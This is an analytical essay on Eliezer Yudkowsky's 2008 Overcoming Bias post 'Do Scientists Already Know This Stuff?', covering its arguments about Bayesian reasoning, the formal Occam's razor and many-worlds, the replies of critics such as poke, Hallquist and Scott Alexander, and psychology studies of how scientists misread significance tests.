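# Yudkowsky's "Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?" and rationalist views of academia

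## What the 2008 post argues

*Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. It appeared on 17 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement written mostly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argues that scientific training does not teach people to reason well when evidence is thin, and that many scientists, including very good ones, therefore reason badly in such cases. The post is short and rather combative, and most of its premises come from essays he had published earlier that week.

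Yudkowsky was 28 and self-taught. He worked on AI at a small nonprofit he had founded, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares date the institute's work on machine superintelligence to 2001. His readers on Overcoming Bias, and from 2009 on the forum LessWrong, formed what people now call the rationalist community, which set out to study and practise better reasoning. His posts from those years are known as the Sequences.

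In April 2008, Yudkowsky began a long series of posts on quantum physics. He says in his guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, that he is not a physicist. He defends the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, and then asks how so many physicists could have failed to accept it. He gives his answer in a closing group of fourteen posts, *Science and Rationality*, of which *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* is the sixth.

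### What the rules of Science permit

Yudkowsky uses "Science" for the idealised rules, chiefly the rule that experiment decides between hypotheses, and "science" for what scientists actually do. In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* he treats those rules as institutional design. The people who overthrew Aristotle's authority chose to trust nobody, including themselves, rather than replace his armchair reasoning with their own. A scientist may be stubbornly attached to a pet theory, but he can win only by making a new prediction, running the experiment and having others replicate it, so his stubbornness produces tests. Following a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Yudkowsky compares this with libertarianism. Libertarians favour little regulation because they distrust fine-sounding plans and the officials who would carry them out, and they rely on voluntary exchange to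 put selfishness to use.

In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky uses a medical example to show that probability theory settles which untested hypothesis deserves belief, while rules of this kind do not. Suppose that 1% of women who come for routine screening have breast cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 80 in 1,070 chance of having cancer, or 7.5%. She may not call the evidence inconclusive and believe what she likes. This is Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs as probabilities and using Bayes's theorem to revise them as evidence arrives. Yudkowsky holds that a correct probability exists even when nobody can calculate it.

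He had learned the difference from his own mistake. In *When Science Can't Help*, he recalls that at 18 he believed, roughly, that consciousness came from closed timelike curves (paths through spacetime that loop back on themselves) hidden in quantum gravity. He had carefully followed what he calls Traditional Rationality, the advice of writers such as Richard Feynman, Carl Sagan and Martin Gardner to make testable claims and give them up when tests fail. His theory made the testable prediction that microtubules, tiny structural tubes inside neurons, would support coherent quantum states. If he had spent ten years testing it, got a negative result and admitted it, he would have broken no rule of Science, but he would have spent those years on an idea that he later thought better reasoning could have ruled out at the start.

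The 17 May post credits Nick Tarleton, a commenter on the blog, with the best summary of the problem, which is that people adopt a private standard of belief as lax as the social one. A scientific community has good reason to let its members test any odd hypothesis that the evidence has not excluded, because it does not trust its elders to decide in advance which are worthless. A person who uses the same standard to decide what to believe will believe far too much. In the libertarian comparison, this is like going from "Cigarettes shouldn't be illegal" to "Go smoke a Marlboro."

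The laxity does little harm where a decisive experiment is easy to run, because the experiment soon corrects the error. Yudkowsky is concerned with questions that will have large consequences later but can't be decisively tested now. His main example is cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of future revival. Nobody has revived a frozen mammal, but nobody would expect to with present technology even if revival will one day work, so the failure is only weak evidence against it. He grants that the correct verdict of Science here is "not proven", and that people who hear this as "false" are misapplying the rules. He adds that some theories are refuted only when the whole species dies.

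### The reply to "poke"

The post opens with an objection from a commenter called "poke", who had written that forming relevant hypotheses is a skill scientists spend a great deal of time on. Poke said that standard descriptions of science may leave this skill out but the actual institution includes it, so the fault lay in Yudkowsky's description. The objection was serious because researchers learn much of what they know by working under experienced scientists, and an outsider who had read only Feynman and Gardner would have missed that knowledge.

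Yudkowsky concedes that he never went through such an apprenticeship. He replies that he knows which mistakes he made at 18 while obeying the published rules, and that he sees plenty of working scientists making the same ones. "I cannot detect any sign that they were better warned than myself," he writes, and he concludes that no standard warning exists.

The inference has a gap, since people ignore warnings they have heard, and a scientist's mistake does not show what his thesis adviser told him. Yudkowsky also argues that mentors are unlikely to pass on the missing advice, because it concerns what to do in a state of deep confusion, before a field has a working theory, and an ordinary mentor seldom has occasion to use it. He says that all a professional scientist gets beyond the popular books is some classes on statistical significance and training in the techniques of an established field.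 He cites no syllabus or survey for this, and his wording is often tentative ("I doubt", "I suspect", "as far as I can tell").

### Four signs of a mysterious answer

The warning he most wishes he had received concerns what he calls mysterious answers to mysterious questions. He had set it out in August 2007 in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, with vitalism as the model case. Vitalists held that living matter moves and grows because it contains a special force, the *élan vital*. Yudkowsky lists four signs of an explanation of this type:

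1. It stops curiosity without changing what anyone expects to observe. A person who attributes the movement of a hand to *élan vital* still cannot say in advance whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it.
2. It has no moving parts. The force is present or absent, and nothing inside it accounts for why it acts as it does.
3. Its supporters cherish their ignorance. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on".
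4. Once the answer is in, the phenomenon is exactly as mysterious as it was before.

The list rests on a point about probability that Yudkowsky had worked out in a longer essay, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. He compares probability to a lump of clay that a forecaster must divide among the possible outcomes, so putting more on one leaves less for the rest. He then scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Take a light that can flash red, green or blue. A theory that fits every colour equally well gives each a third, and scores about −1.6 bits whatever happens. A theory that puts 80% on green and 10% on each of the others scores −0.3 bits if the light flashes green and −3.3 if it does not. The second theory risks a worse score than the first for the chance of a better one. *Élan vital* resembles the first, since it fits any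 behaviour of living things.

One reader objected that vitalism must have ruled something out, because the essay says that the laboratory synthesis of urea, a product of living bodies, was a blow to it. A reply in the thread agreed, saying that every such theory at least rules out the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. So a mysterious answer can be falsifiable, which matters for the 2008 post's main target.

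Yudkowsky criticises Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who holds that consciousness depends on quantum gravity. Yudkowsky held a similar view at 18. He accepts that the claim is testable. If it is true, neurons should contain a coherent quantum superposition whose collapse helps to process information, and no computable simulation of a neuron's fine anatomy should reproduce its behaviour. His complaint would stand even if these predictions succeeded. He argues that someone who accepts the theory expects nothing new about why a brain thinks "I think therefore I am" or why red looks red, yet feels that he now knows the cause.

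Penrose's theory shows the fourth sign on the list most clearly. It shows the first only in part, since it does change what a physiologist should expect to find in a neuron. The second also applies only in part, because the theory has moving parts at the level of physics but none that connect the physics to the experience. The third fits badly. Yudkowsky quotes nothing in which Penrose takes pride in ignorance, and Penrose names experiments that could refute him, so he seems to treat the subject as open to inquiry.

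### Many-worlds and the length of a theory

Yudkowsky's other example from physics is what he calls "the single-world fiasco". When a physicist measures a particle that may be on the left or the right, the standard equations give a wave function with two parts. In one, the particle is on the left, the instrument reads "left" and the physicist sees "left"; in the other, all three are "right". Any physicist remembers seeing only one result. Collapse theories add a rule that makes one of the parts disappear. The many-worlds interpretation does not change the equations, and both parts continue.

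According to *The Dilemma*, from earlier that week, physicists who resist many-worlds are following the rules of Science, which require a new theory to beat the old one with a new prediction. Many-worlds offers no prediction that anyone can yet test. Yudkowsky argues that Bayesian reasoning leads to a different conclusion because it also counts simplicity. He uses a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis starts with a lower probability the longer its shortest full description is. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, takes this idea to its limit. It treats every computable hypothesis as a program, gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, and adjusts all the weights according to the data. No computer can run it in full, but it defines simplicity in a way that does not depend on taste.

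If one theory needs 20 more bits of description than another, to take an invented figure, its starting probability is lower by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. Bayes's theorem multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two theories assigned to the evidence. If both assigned the same probability to every result so far, that ratio is one and the odds stay at about a million to one. Yudkowsky can therefore declare a winner without a new experiment. He says that one could write collapse and many-worlds as two programs and count the lines, but he does not produce the programs, and readers of *The Dilemma* were already asking which programming language to use for the count.

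This measure of simplicity counts a theory's rules, not the things those rules produce, so a theory with countless unseen worlds can still be the simpler one. *More Intuition-Building On Non-Empirical Science* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that the process that makes wave functions collapse is one more assumption, while the additional worlds follow from assumptions already in place.

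Yudkowsky writes of the physicists, "Clearly, no one told them about the formal definition of Occam's Razor." "Clearly" is too strong, because the argument from simplicity to many-worlds was familiar within physics. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson names the physicist David Deutsch as someone who often makes it. A probabilistic razor was also known among scientists at large. The astronomer Jefferys and the statistician Berger had explained one in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, published in the magazine *American Scientist*. The version based on program length was less familiar. A commenter on *The Dilemma* observed that perhaps half of all statisticians were not Bayesians, and that few of the Bayesians had heard of Solomonoff induction. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that physicists do not learn it, but also makes their ignorance less scandalous.

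### Forecasts, emergence and God

The remaining examples concern scientists speaking outside their specialities. When journalists ask them about the future, some describe life in 2050 in detail. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone taught them about the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone. Added details make a story feel more likely because they make it more vivid and closer to what people imagine, but each one can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. Suppose a forecast contains five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the odds are two to one against the forecast even if every sentence in it is plausible. Yudkowsky thinks the fallacy cannot have entered the traditional apprenticeship because psychologists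 had described it only a few decades earlier.

He is harsher about "emergence" and "complexity". These words are vague enough that people can credit them with almost anything good, and the more they are credited with, the more attractive they become. He alleges that whole academic subfields rest on this kind of mistake, but he doesn't name any. This is the first danger sign again, because saying that intelligence "emerges" from neurons does not help anyone predict what the neurons will do.

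Yudkowsky's last example is religion. "Half of all the scientists out there still believe they believe in God!" he writes, without giving a source for the figure. The example persuades only readers who already share his view that the evidence is plainly against God. For them, it illustrates his wider complaint that many scientists apply their standards only in the laboratory and elsewhere believe whatever nobody has definitely disproved.

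### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky concedes more to poke than the post's tone suggests. He notes that great scientists often have several great students, and that this may well be because they pass on skills they cannot describe. A lucky student with a famous mentor may be told to work on the field's important problems, or to take more care than journal editors demand. Yudkowsky denies only that such guidance is standard, so the disagreement is about what the average scientist receives. He also thinks that if the great mentors cannot write their guidance down, nobody understands it very well. He conceded more a few days later in *Faster Than Science*, another post in the group. According to the guide's summary of that post, science would be stuck if some people could not find the right answer before overwhelming proof arrived, since somebody has to choose which hypotheses to test.

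Yudkowsky also writes that science might not get done at all if the profession demanded more of its average member. He says the existing minimum, abandoning a theory once the evidence against it becomes crushing, has been enough to build a technological civilisation.

In the next post, *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, Yudkowsky applies the criticism to his own alternative. He writes, "There is no known procedure you can follow that makes your reasoning defensible," and includes Bayesian methods in this. They have no textbooks for everyday use and no elderly mentors, nobody can carry out the full calculation, and a person who corrects for a bias cannot tell whether he has corrected too far. Yudkowsky had already warned in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that one error in a hundred steps can lead such reasoning anywhere. As in a detailed forecast, the probabilities multiply, so if each of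 a hundred independent steps is 99% reliable, all of them hold only about 37% of the time. Yudkowsky says he found a real flaw in the reasoning of *No Safe Defense* while revising it, and left it in so that readers would not feel safe taking his advice.

### Three claims in one

The post conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that scientific training doesn't teach the skills of reasoning from thin evidence. Syllabuses, textbooks and studies of mentoring could confirm or refute this, but Yudkowsky offers his own impression of the training. The second is that most scientists lack these skills. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because people learn many things that nobody teaches them. Yudkowsky supports it with a handful of conspicuous cases, chosen because he thinks them wrong. Measuring how common the failing is would require testing ordinary scientists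 on problems with known answers and comparing them with other people.

The remaining claim, that the skills can be taught, is implied more than argued. The guide's summary of the post says only that "maybe someday" they will be part of standard training. Yudkowsky had given a reason for caution in *The Dilemma*, where he discusses Robert Aumann, the Nobel laureate who proved that Bayesian agents with the same prior beliefs cannot agree to disagree. Aumann was also an Orthodox Jew who had helped a project to test the Torah for hidden prophecies, though he concluded that it had failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky worried that even someone like Aumann, after learning Solomonoff induction, might think he could forget about the experimental method. He added that most scientists will not reach Aumann's level.

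## The case against the post, and the replies

Yudkowsky's claim about training met informed resistance at once, because some of his readers had been through the training and he had not.

### What apprentices learn by example

A reader with research experience answered the post in a long comment in May 2008. The reader agreed that science courses and internships had left out many of Yudkowsky's good points, but wrote that an apprenticeship teaches much more than "hypothesis, experiment, conclusion". Trainees learn, mostly from examples, which questions and guesses count as legitimate in their subfield. They learn to stick to known mechanisms and to hypotheses that sound like earlier successes, and to keep out of any subfield whose results and traditions they have not absorbed.

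A scientist with those habits would reject the theory Yudkowsky held at 18, Penrose's theory of consciousness, and detailed forecasts of life in 2050. Many scientists the reader knew did regard Penrose and the futurists as unscientific. Poke, whose objection had prompted the post, added that Penrose had published his theory in a popular book outside his own field, and that specialists had not taken it seriously. Poke believed it had hurt Penrose's standing in physics. So scientists do get a kind of warning, although Yudkowsky could find no sign of one. Penrose had served his apprenticeship and went ahead anyway, but his colleagues seem to have heeded the warning.

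Other readers thought Yudkowsky had confused a simplified account of science with the institution. One took him to be saying that a person could count as a scientist while generating hypotheses with a robot-controlled Ouija board, and suggested that such a person would struggle to get a grant. Peter Turney, who had a PhD in philosophy of science, commented on *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* that "Science" in these posts was essentially Karl Popper's account, which later philosophers had heavily criticised. Popper held that a theory is scientific if an observation could refute it. Turney pointed out that an observation is itself a small theory, which might also be false. He still agreed with Yudkowsky's general view, and said he had reached it by the conventional route.

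LessWrong readers reread the post in 2012, and several with scientific training doubted that its "rare personal secrets" were rare. One said that the advice to be more careful than journal editors demand was correct but "pretty standard". The same reader thought that working on a field's most important problems was likely to end in failure without luck, and cited Einstein as someone who achieved very little after moving from tractable problems to deep ones. Another had learned early from an adviser how to recognise confirmation bias and publication bias, and wondered whether this was just luck. A student finishing a first degree guessed that most of these ideas circulate among scientists, but that any one scientist meets only a few of them.

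That guess is close to what Yudkowsky had conceded about lucky students. Accounts from a few volunteers on a rationalist forum can't show what is typical, and the accounts differed. In another LessWrong discussion, an engineer reported earning a PhD without taking a single class on how to do science, and picking up only some habits from advisers.

Yudkowsky's best defence is in the long 2008 comment itself. The commenter said that the lessons taught by example transfer badly between subfields and don't teach anyone to do revolutionary science. They also lead scientists to dismiss both a detailed story about 2050 and the plain statement that AI may well destroy the world "by one means or another", because neither resembles established work. The two deserve different treatment because the plain statement can come true in many ways, so a scientist who rejects both as unfamiliar is right about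 the story only by accident.

Poke denied that scientists need any general skill of this sort, arguing that scientists and theologians reason with the same faculties and that scientists do better because they inherited better problems. People working on mechanics in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries found a loose thread, and each length they pulled out has let their successors pull out more. This is a plausible account of progress in an established field, but Yudkowsky was writing about people who have no such thread to pull, and it doesn't help them. The critics did show that professional training involves much more than the statistics classes and standard techniques Yudkowsky described, but they did not refute his narrower claim that it leaves out general skills for reasoning from thin evidence.

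### Superman and the police

In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality". He had signed up for cryonics and donated money for work on AI risk, so he was not a hostile outsider. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published a long reply that August on Slate Star Codex, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. The account of Hallquist's argument here relies on Alexander's quotations.

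Hallquist was willing to suppose that an ideal reasoner would not follow the rules of science, but he saw no reason for humans, who are not ideal reasoners, to drop them. He compared dropping them to advocating anarchism because a world with Superman would need no police. Borrowing from Robin Hanson, he added that most people are safe because they live in peaceful societies, not because they can fight. Science may likewise be a system of social rules because ordinary people have no other way to make progress on very hard questions.

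He also argued that finding fault with experts achieves little without a better method. His example was *The Failures of Eld Science*, a piece of fiction that Yudkowsky published five days before the post. In it, a teacher in a future order of Bayesians complains that past scientists thought thirty years an acceptable time to spend on a problem. Hallquist objected that one either has a faster method or doesn't, and that wishing for speed does not supply it. A student in the story offers the less insulting explanation that confusion about quantum physics had no immediate effect on technology, so nobody needed the answer as desperately as the builders of the atomic bomb had needed theirs.

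Readers on LessWrong have made a stronger case for the rules of science than Hallquist did. A scientist has to convince sceptical colleagues, who know different things and so start from different probabilities. He also gains from being right, and will look harder for arguments in his favour than for arguments against. Suppose there are four good arguments on each side of a question, and each one doubles the odds in its direction. All eight together leave the odds unchanged. A colleague who hears only the favourable four, and takes them at face value, will multiply the odds by 16 without making an arithmetic mistake. The rules guard against this one-sided selection as well as against muddled thinking, so better reasoners with conflicting interests would still want them.

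Alexander replied that clear thinking is a skill, but that people don't treat it like other skills. Nobody would trust a rocket scientist who had never opened a textbook on rockets, he argued, yet society gives its hardest questions to people who have never studied how to think, because no graduate school teaches it and no good evidence-based textbook exists. He called the Sequences "a cry for textbooks". He thought people needed both expertise and clear thinking, and described a group of PhDs and MDs who had skilfully analysed the methylation cycle, a set of chemical reactions in cells, but then claimed their analysis proved that vaccines cause autism.

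His better argument, drawn from his own work, was that "trust the experts" is useless advice to someone whose experts disagree, or who has just become the expert. Patients asked him whether a drug was safe, or whether therapy would help them more than pills. Two of the leading psychiatrists in his state, both his mentors, gave him opposite answers, and each assured him that the research obviously supported their own view. His patients could not wait fifty years for more studies.

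This shows why a better method would be worth having, but not that Yudkowsky had one. Calling his posts a cry for textbooks comes close to admitting that he didn't. Alexander claimed only that rationalists had some "tiny preliminary seeds" of the art. Three years later, in Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), he reported a widespread feeling among rationalists that they had made the least progress on the art of rationality, while AI alignment and effective altruism had grown into serious fields.

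One of Yudkowsky's own attempts to outdo the experts went rather badly. Citing the journalist Gary Taubes, he wrote that dietary scientists had killed millions by ignoring their own evidence. In his Slate Star Codex reply, Alexander defended parts of this, including the figure of millions, but he judged about half of Taubes's claims wrong and called Yudkowsky's reading of Taubes unsophisticated. Alexander added that Yudkowsky had once sent him a diet book to assess and had listened when told it was wrong. Yudkowsky was sensible to listen, but he was relying on someone with medical training, as people ordinarily do.

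### When a significant result is not enough

For readers who did not trust the quantum physics series, Alexander offered an example from parapsychology. An unusually well-conducted meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, had found evidence for psychic powers with a p-value below 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, which is overwhelming by the usual standard of significance. Alexander held that a Bayesian should still not believe in psychic powers, because such powers make no sense given everything else known about the world. He respected Yudkowsky's decision not to use an example like this, because people would have assumed that only parapsychology was at issue and that real science was safe.

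The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong if psychic powers did not exist and the experiments were sound. It doesn't account for faulty methods, selective publication or fraud. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the odds against psychic powers start at a million to one, and that a meta-analysis this impressive would turn up 90% of the time if the powers were real and, because of such flaws, 10% of the time if they were not. The result then favours psychic powers by a factor of nine, which reduces the odds against them to about 111,000 to one. The tiny p-value makes little difference because the experiments were always more likely to go wrong through such flaws than through chance.

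The example shows Yudkowsky was right that a hypothesis can pass its test and still not deserve belief, but it gives less support to his complaint about scientists. Alexander remarked that people all withhold belief this way already under the right circumstances, and if so, scientists do it without Yudkowsky's warnings. The remaining task is to work out the method exactly, so that nobody uses it to dismiss a result that is surprising but true.

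Alexander also used the example to argue that Yudkowsky wanted science to be stricter. He compared Yudkowsky to a Soviet citizen who complains that one Stalin is not enough and the country needs fifty. The argument holds for psychic powers, where Bayesian reasoning forbids a belief that a significance test would allow. But with many-worlds, Bayesian reasoning lets Yudkowsky be confident before anyone has run a decisive experiment. A physicist who prefers to wait for the experiment could fairly call that lax, though Yudkowsky would call it strict too, since he thinks the evidence allows only one conclusion.

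### Which language counts the bits?

In the same passage, Alexander wrote that parapsychology has "an ungodly level of Kolmogorov complexity". Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, and the formal version of Occam's razor uses it to measure complexity. Nobody has calculated it for parapsychology, and there is no general method for calculating it. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those keep running, and no general procedure can determine whether each will eventually produce the description or run forever. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable for the same reason.

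One reader of the post asked a physics professor about Solomonoff induction, and the professor had never heard of it. Another reader wondered why the professor should have, since an ordinary sense of simplicity works in nearly every practical case. Physicists were already using that sense. Aaronson, for example, has written that he, like most people in his field, used to dismiss theories of physical collapse as too contrived. He later became agnostic about physical collapse, partly because nobody fully understands how quantum mechanics fits with gravity.

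A second difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that in one programming language the shortest program for many-worlds takes 500 bits and the shortest for a collapse theory takes 520. Many-worlds then starts about a million to one ahead. Now suppose the language gains a 5-bit instruction that can replace 40 bits of the collapse program. The collapse program shrinks to 485 bits, while the many-worlds program stays at 500. Collapse now leads by 15 bits, or 32,768 to one, because the language changed and not because of any new fact about physics.

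A defender can object that the second language is rigged, because somebody has hidden the complexity of collapse inside an instruction. That objection seems reasonable, but it assumes a standard for what a fair language may contain, and there is no agreed standard. The effect of changing languages is limited, though. A program of fixed length can translate any general-purpose language into any other, so the change can lengthen a theory's shortest description by no more than the length of that translator. If the difference between two theories' shortest descriptions is larger than the combined length of the translators in both directions, switching between those languages can't reverse which theory is simpler. The translators between independently designed languages are likely to be much longer than 20 bits. The razor can therefore reliably count against a theory that is far more complicated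 than its rival, but it isn't reliable when the two are close in complexity.

Evidence can also make the choice of language unimportant. If one theory gives each new result twice the probability that its rival does, twenty results cancel a disadvantage of 20 bits. But this works only when the theories predict different things. Yudkowsky needed the razor most for his argument about theories that have assigned the same probability to every result so far. Those results leave the starting odds unchanged, so this is also where the choice of language matters most.

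His defenders answer that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Under the formal version of Occam's razor, a physicist should count a theory's rules and not its worlds, and a forecaster should treat every added detail as making a prediction less probable. One LessWrong reader argued that knowing how a reasoner with unlimited computing power would work helps people design practical approximations, and another said that small AI programs had learned to play video games using a computable version of the ideal. A third pointed to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who reported that Bayesian analysis of magnetic resonance data had improved resolution by orders of magnitude over the older method.

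The last example supports much less than its author wanted. Jaynes was describing a statistical technique applied to a well-defined signal, which needs no universal measure of simplicity. A researcher in the same discussion complained that people on LessWrong keep confusing Bayes's theorem, Bayesian statistics and Bayesian theories of knowledge. He added that Jaynes, despite his methods, was badly confused about Bell's inequalities, a central result in quantum physics. The formal razor is a reasonable guide to what simplicity means, but it can't justify Yudkowsky's certainty about many-worlds unless someone writes the two programs and defends the choice of language.

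### Sounding like a crank

The reader who wrote the long 2008 comment was on Yudkowsky's side, and had become more hopeful about his plans for AI after reading the latest posts, but feared "rhetorical disaster". Another commenter had already pointed out that railing against mainstream science is a common mark of the crackpot. The reader added that people take offence and suspect bad motives when a man talks too much about knowledge and powers that only he possesses, especially if he caricatures his competitors. Under *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, a commenter called bambi complained of Yudkowsky's "rather bizarre bitterness" and said that in science, negative results are forgiven but hardly ever rewarded.

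Part of this worry is practical, since Yudkowsky was insulting the scientists whose reasoning he wanted to change. The resemblance to cranks is also some evidence against him, because a reader who cannot follow the quantum mechanics has to judge by outward signs, and most amateurs who say that physicists have blundered are wrong. Hanson made a related point in the same thread about Yudkowsky's suggestion that people who lose faith in the sanity of those around them become able to judge strange ideas on their merits. Hanson thought that this loss of faith makes some people more rational and others more deluded, so it is common among both the best and the worst reasoners.

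The obvious way to defend Yudkowsky is to look past his tone at what he did. Hallquist had complained that Yudkowsky never sent readers to the physicists who disagree with him. In his Slate Star Codex reply, Alexander quoted the opening post of the quantum series, where Yudkowsky warns that a sizeable community of scientists holds other views. He also quoted a comment in which Yudkowsky tells readers to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trust. Hallquist had also written that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics would work, but Yudkowsky had given a probability of 80 to 90% only to the core technology working. He thought humanity's survival was the least likely of the conditions cryonics depends on, and refused to put a number on it. These quotations answer the charges, though Alexander still found him "overconfident as heck a lot of the time".

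In *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info*, a LessWrong contributor defended Yudkowsky differently, arguing that much of his blogging had introduced standard concepts from academic fields such as philosophy, whereas a crank would have invented his own. But if the concepts are standard, some academics must already know them, which counts against the 2008 post. The contributor was mainly warning readers not to overrate Yudkowsky. In a psychology experiment, people rated those assigned to ask quiz questions above those assigned to answer them, even though they knew the roles were random. A blogger has the same advantage because he picks the subjects he knows best and his readers seldom see him discuss others.

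A later critic blamed Yudkowsky for a different harm, saying that his confident treatment of quantum physics led readers to think physicists were morons and then to adopt wild beliefs of their own. The critic offered only an impression, without measurements. In Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, Alexander addressed the familiar charge that rationalists want to throw out the academic system and teach themselves everything. He thought such attacks mix basic mistakes with fair criticisms that rationalists had already made of earlier versions of their movement.

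### Did he want to replace science?

Readers disagree about how much Yudkowsky was proposing to change. In a long argument on LessWrong, one reader said the quantum series led up to a proposal to replace science with Bayesian reasoning, and that the forum then "quietly forgot" the proposal without admitting the mistake. Another replied that Yudkowsky had only told individuals to trust Bayesian reasoning where it conflicts with science. The first reader thought this amounted to the same thing, because if the method is reliably better for individuals, professional science ought to adopt it.

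That doesn't follow, because the best method depends on who is using it. Someone with a good memory will get through a hedge maze fastest by learning the route beforehand, while others may do better by turning left at every fork. A group also differs from a person, because Bayes's theorem doesn't determine what its members believe together. If one scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, they need some public procedure for settling the matter.

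Yudkowsky's own words support the second reader. In *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* he accepts the lax rules as a social standard and objects only when people adopt them as a private one. He also worries that even Aumann might abandon the experimental method, which suggests that he doesn't want to abolish it himself. He did hope that scientists would one day learn the missing skills in their training, but that would be a reform of science.

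Yudkowsky is partly to blame for the confusion. He titled one essay *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, as though readers had to pick one, and he wrote fiction in which Bayesians look back on the science of his own day as a failed predecessor. He also gives no rule for telling when a person's own reasoning is good enough to justify spending money or a career on a belief before there is enough evidence to satisfy their colleagues.

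## Evidence on what scientists learn and how they reason

Psychologists had been measuring much of what Yudkowsky and poke disagreed about for decades, though Yudkowsky cites none of their work in the post.

### Two years of graduate school

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett gave University of Michigan students a reasoning test at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third. Both tests were completed by 24 students in psychology, 87 in medicine, 77 in law and 18 in chemistry.

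Many of the questions had nothing to do with research. One was why the leading batter usually averages about .450 two weeks into a baseball season, although nobody has ever finished a season that high. The right answer was that a high average over so few games may be luck. In another, a mayor credited an inexperienced police chief with a 12% fall in crime. The strongest rebuttal was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size.

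On questions like these, the psychology students improved dramatically and the medical students substantially, while the law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. The psychology, medical and law students all got better at problems of "if–then" logic, but the chemistry students did not. Practice doesn't explain the gains, because another 129 medical students who took the test twice in six weeks scored no higher the second time. General maturing is also an unlikely explanation, since all four groups made similar small gains in verbal reasoning.

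The researchers then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the social branches of psychology, first-years got 40.5% of the statistical and methodological questions right and third-years 64.2%. In chemistry, the scores were 29.0% and 33.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Psychologists in laboratory branches, such as physiological psychology, showed no improvement either, though there were only 17 of them. Lehman and colleagues think chemists rarely encounter uncertain events or causes that are hard to separate in their early training, so they have little opportunity to learn the rules for handling them.

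Yudkowsky dismissed a scientist's professional training as "some frequentist stats classes" plus standard techniques. In psychology and medicine, such training apparently carries over to questions about baseball and crime, which is more than he allowed. But most of the scientists he criticised were physicists, and the study included none. If physics students resemble chemistry students, his low opinion of their training may be about right. The questions also came with enough information to answer them, and learning to distrust a two-week batting average does not by itself teach someone to judge cryonics. The study gives modest support to poke's view of what training can do, but leaves open whether it prepares anyone for questions with very little evidence.

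### Misreading a significance test

Psychologists did best in that study, but they have also supplied much of the evidence that scientists make elementary statistical errors. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 84 people at psychologists' professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result, with a test statistic of 2.23. They then asked how likely a further group of 10 was to give a significant result on its own, by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%.

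If the true effect equals the first experiment's estimate, halving the sample divides the expected statistic by the square root of two, to 1.58. This is just below the threshold of 1.645, so the second experiment will reach significance a little less than half the time. The respondents expected a small sample to resemble the population far more closely than it does.

The errors extend to what the tests mean. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, gave psychologists and students at German universities six common but false interpretations of a significant result. One was that the test had shown the probability that there was no real effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, report that every student, 89.7% of the research psychologists and 80% of the people who taught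 methodology made at least one mistake.

This error matters for Yudkowsky's argument because people who make it ignore how plausible the hypothesis was before the test. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true ones and give false positives for 5% of the rest. They will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. A researcher who reads the 5% threshold as the chance that a positive result is wrong will be far too confident.

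Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested understanding of confidence intervals, which many reformers had recommended instead. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. They gave Dutch psychologists and psychology students six false statements about one such interval. On average, 442 first-years with no training in statistical inference accepted 3.51 of the statements, 34 master's students accepted 3.24, and 118 researchers accepted 3.45. Random guessing would have averaged three. Only three of the researchers rejected all six statements. Errors were almost uncorrelated with self-rated statistical experience (r = 0.04).

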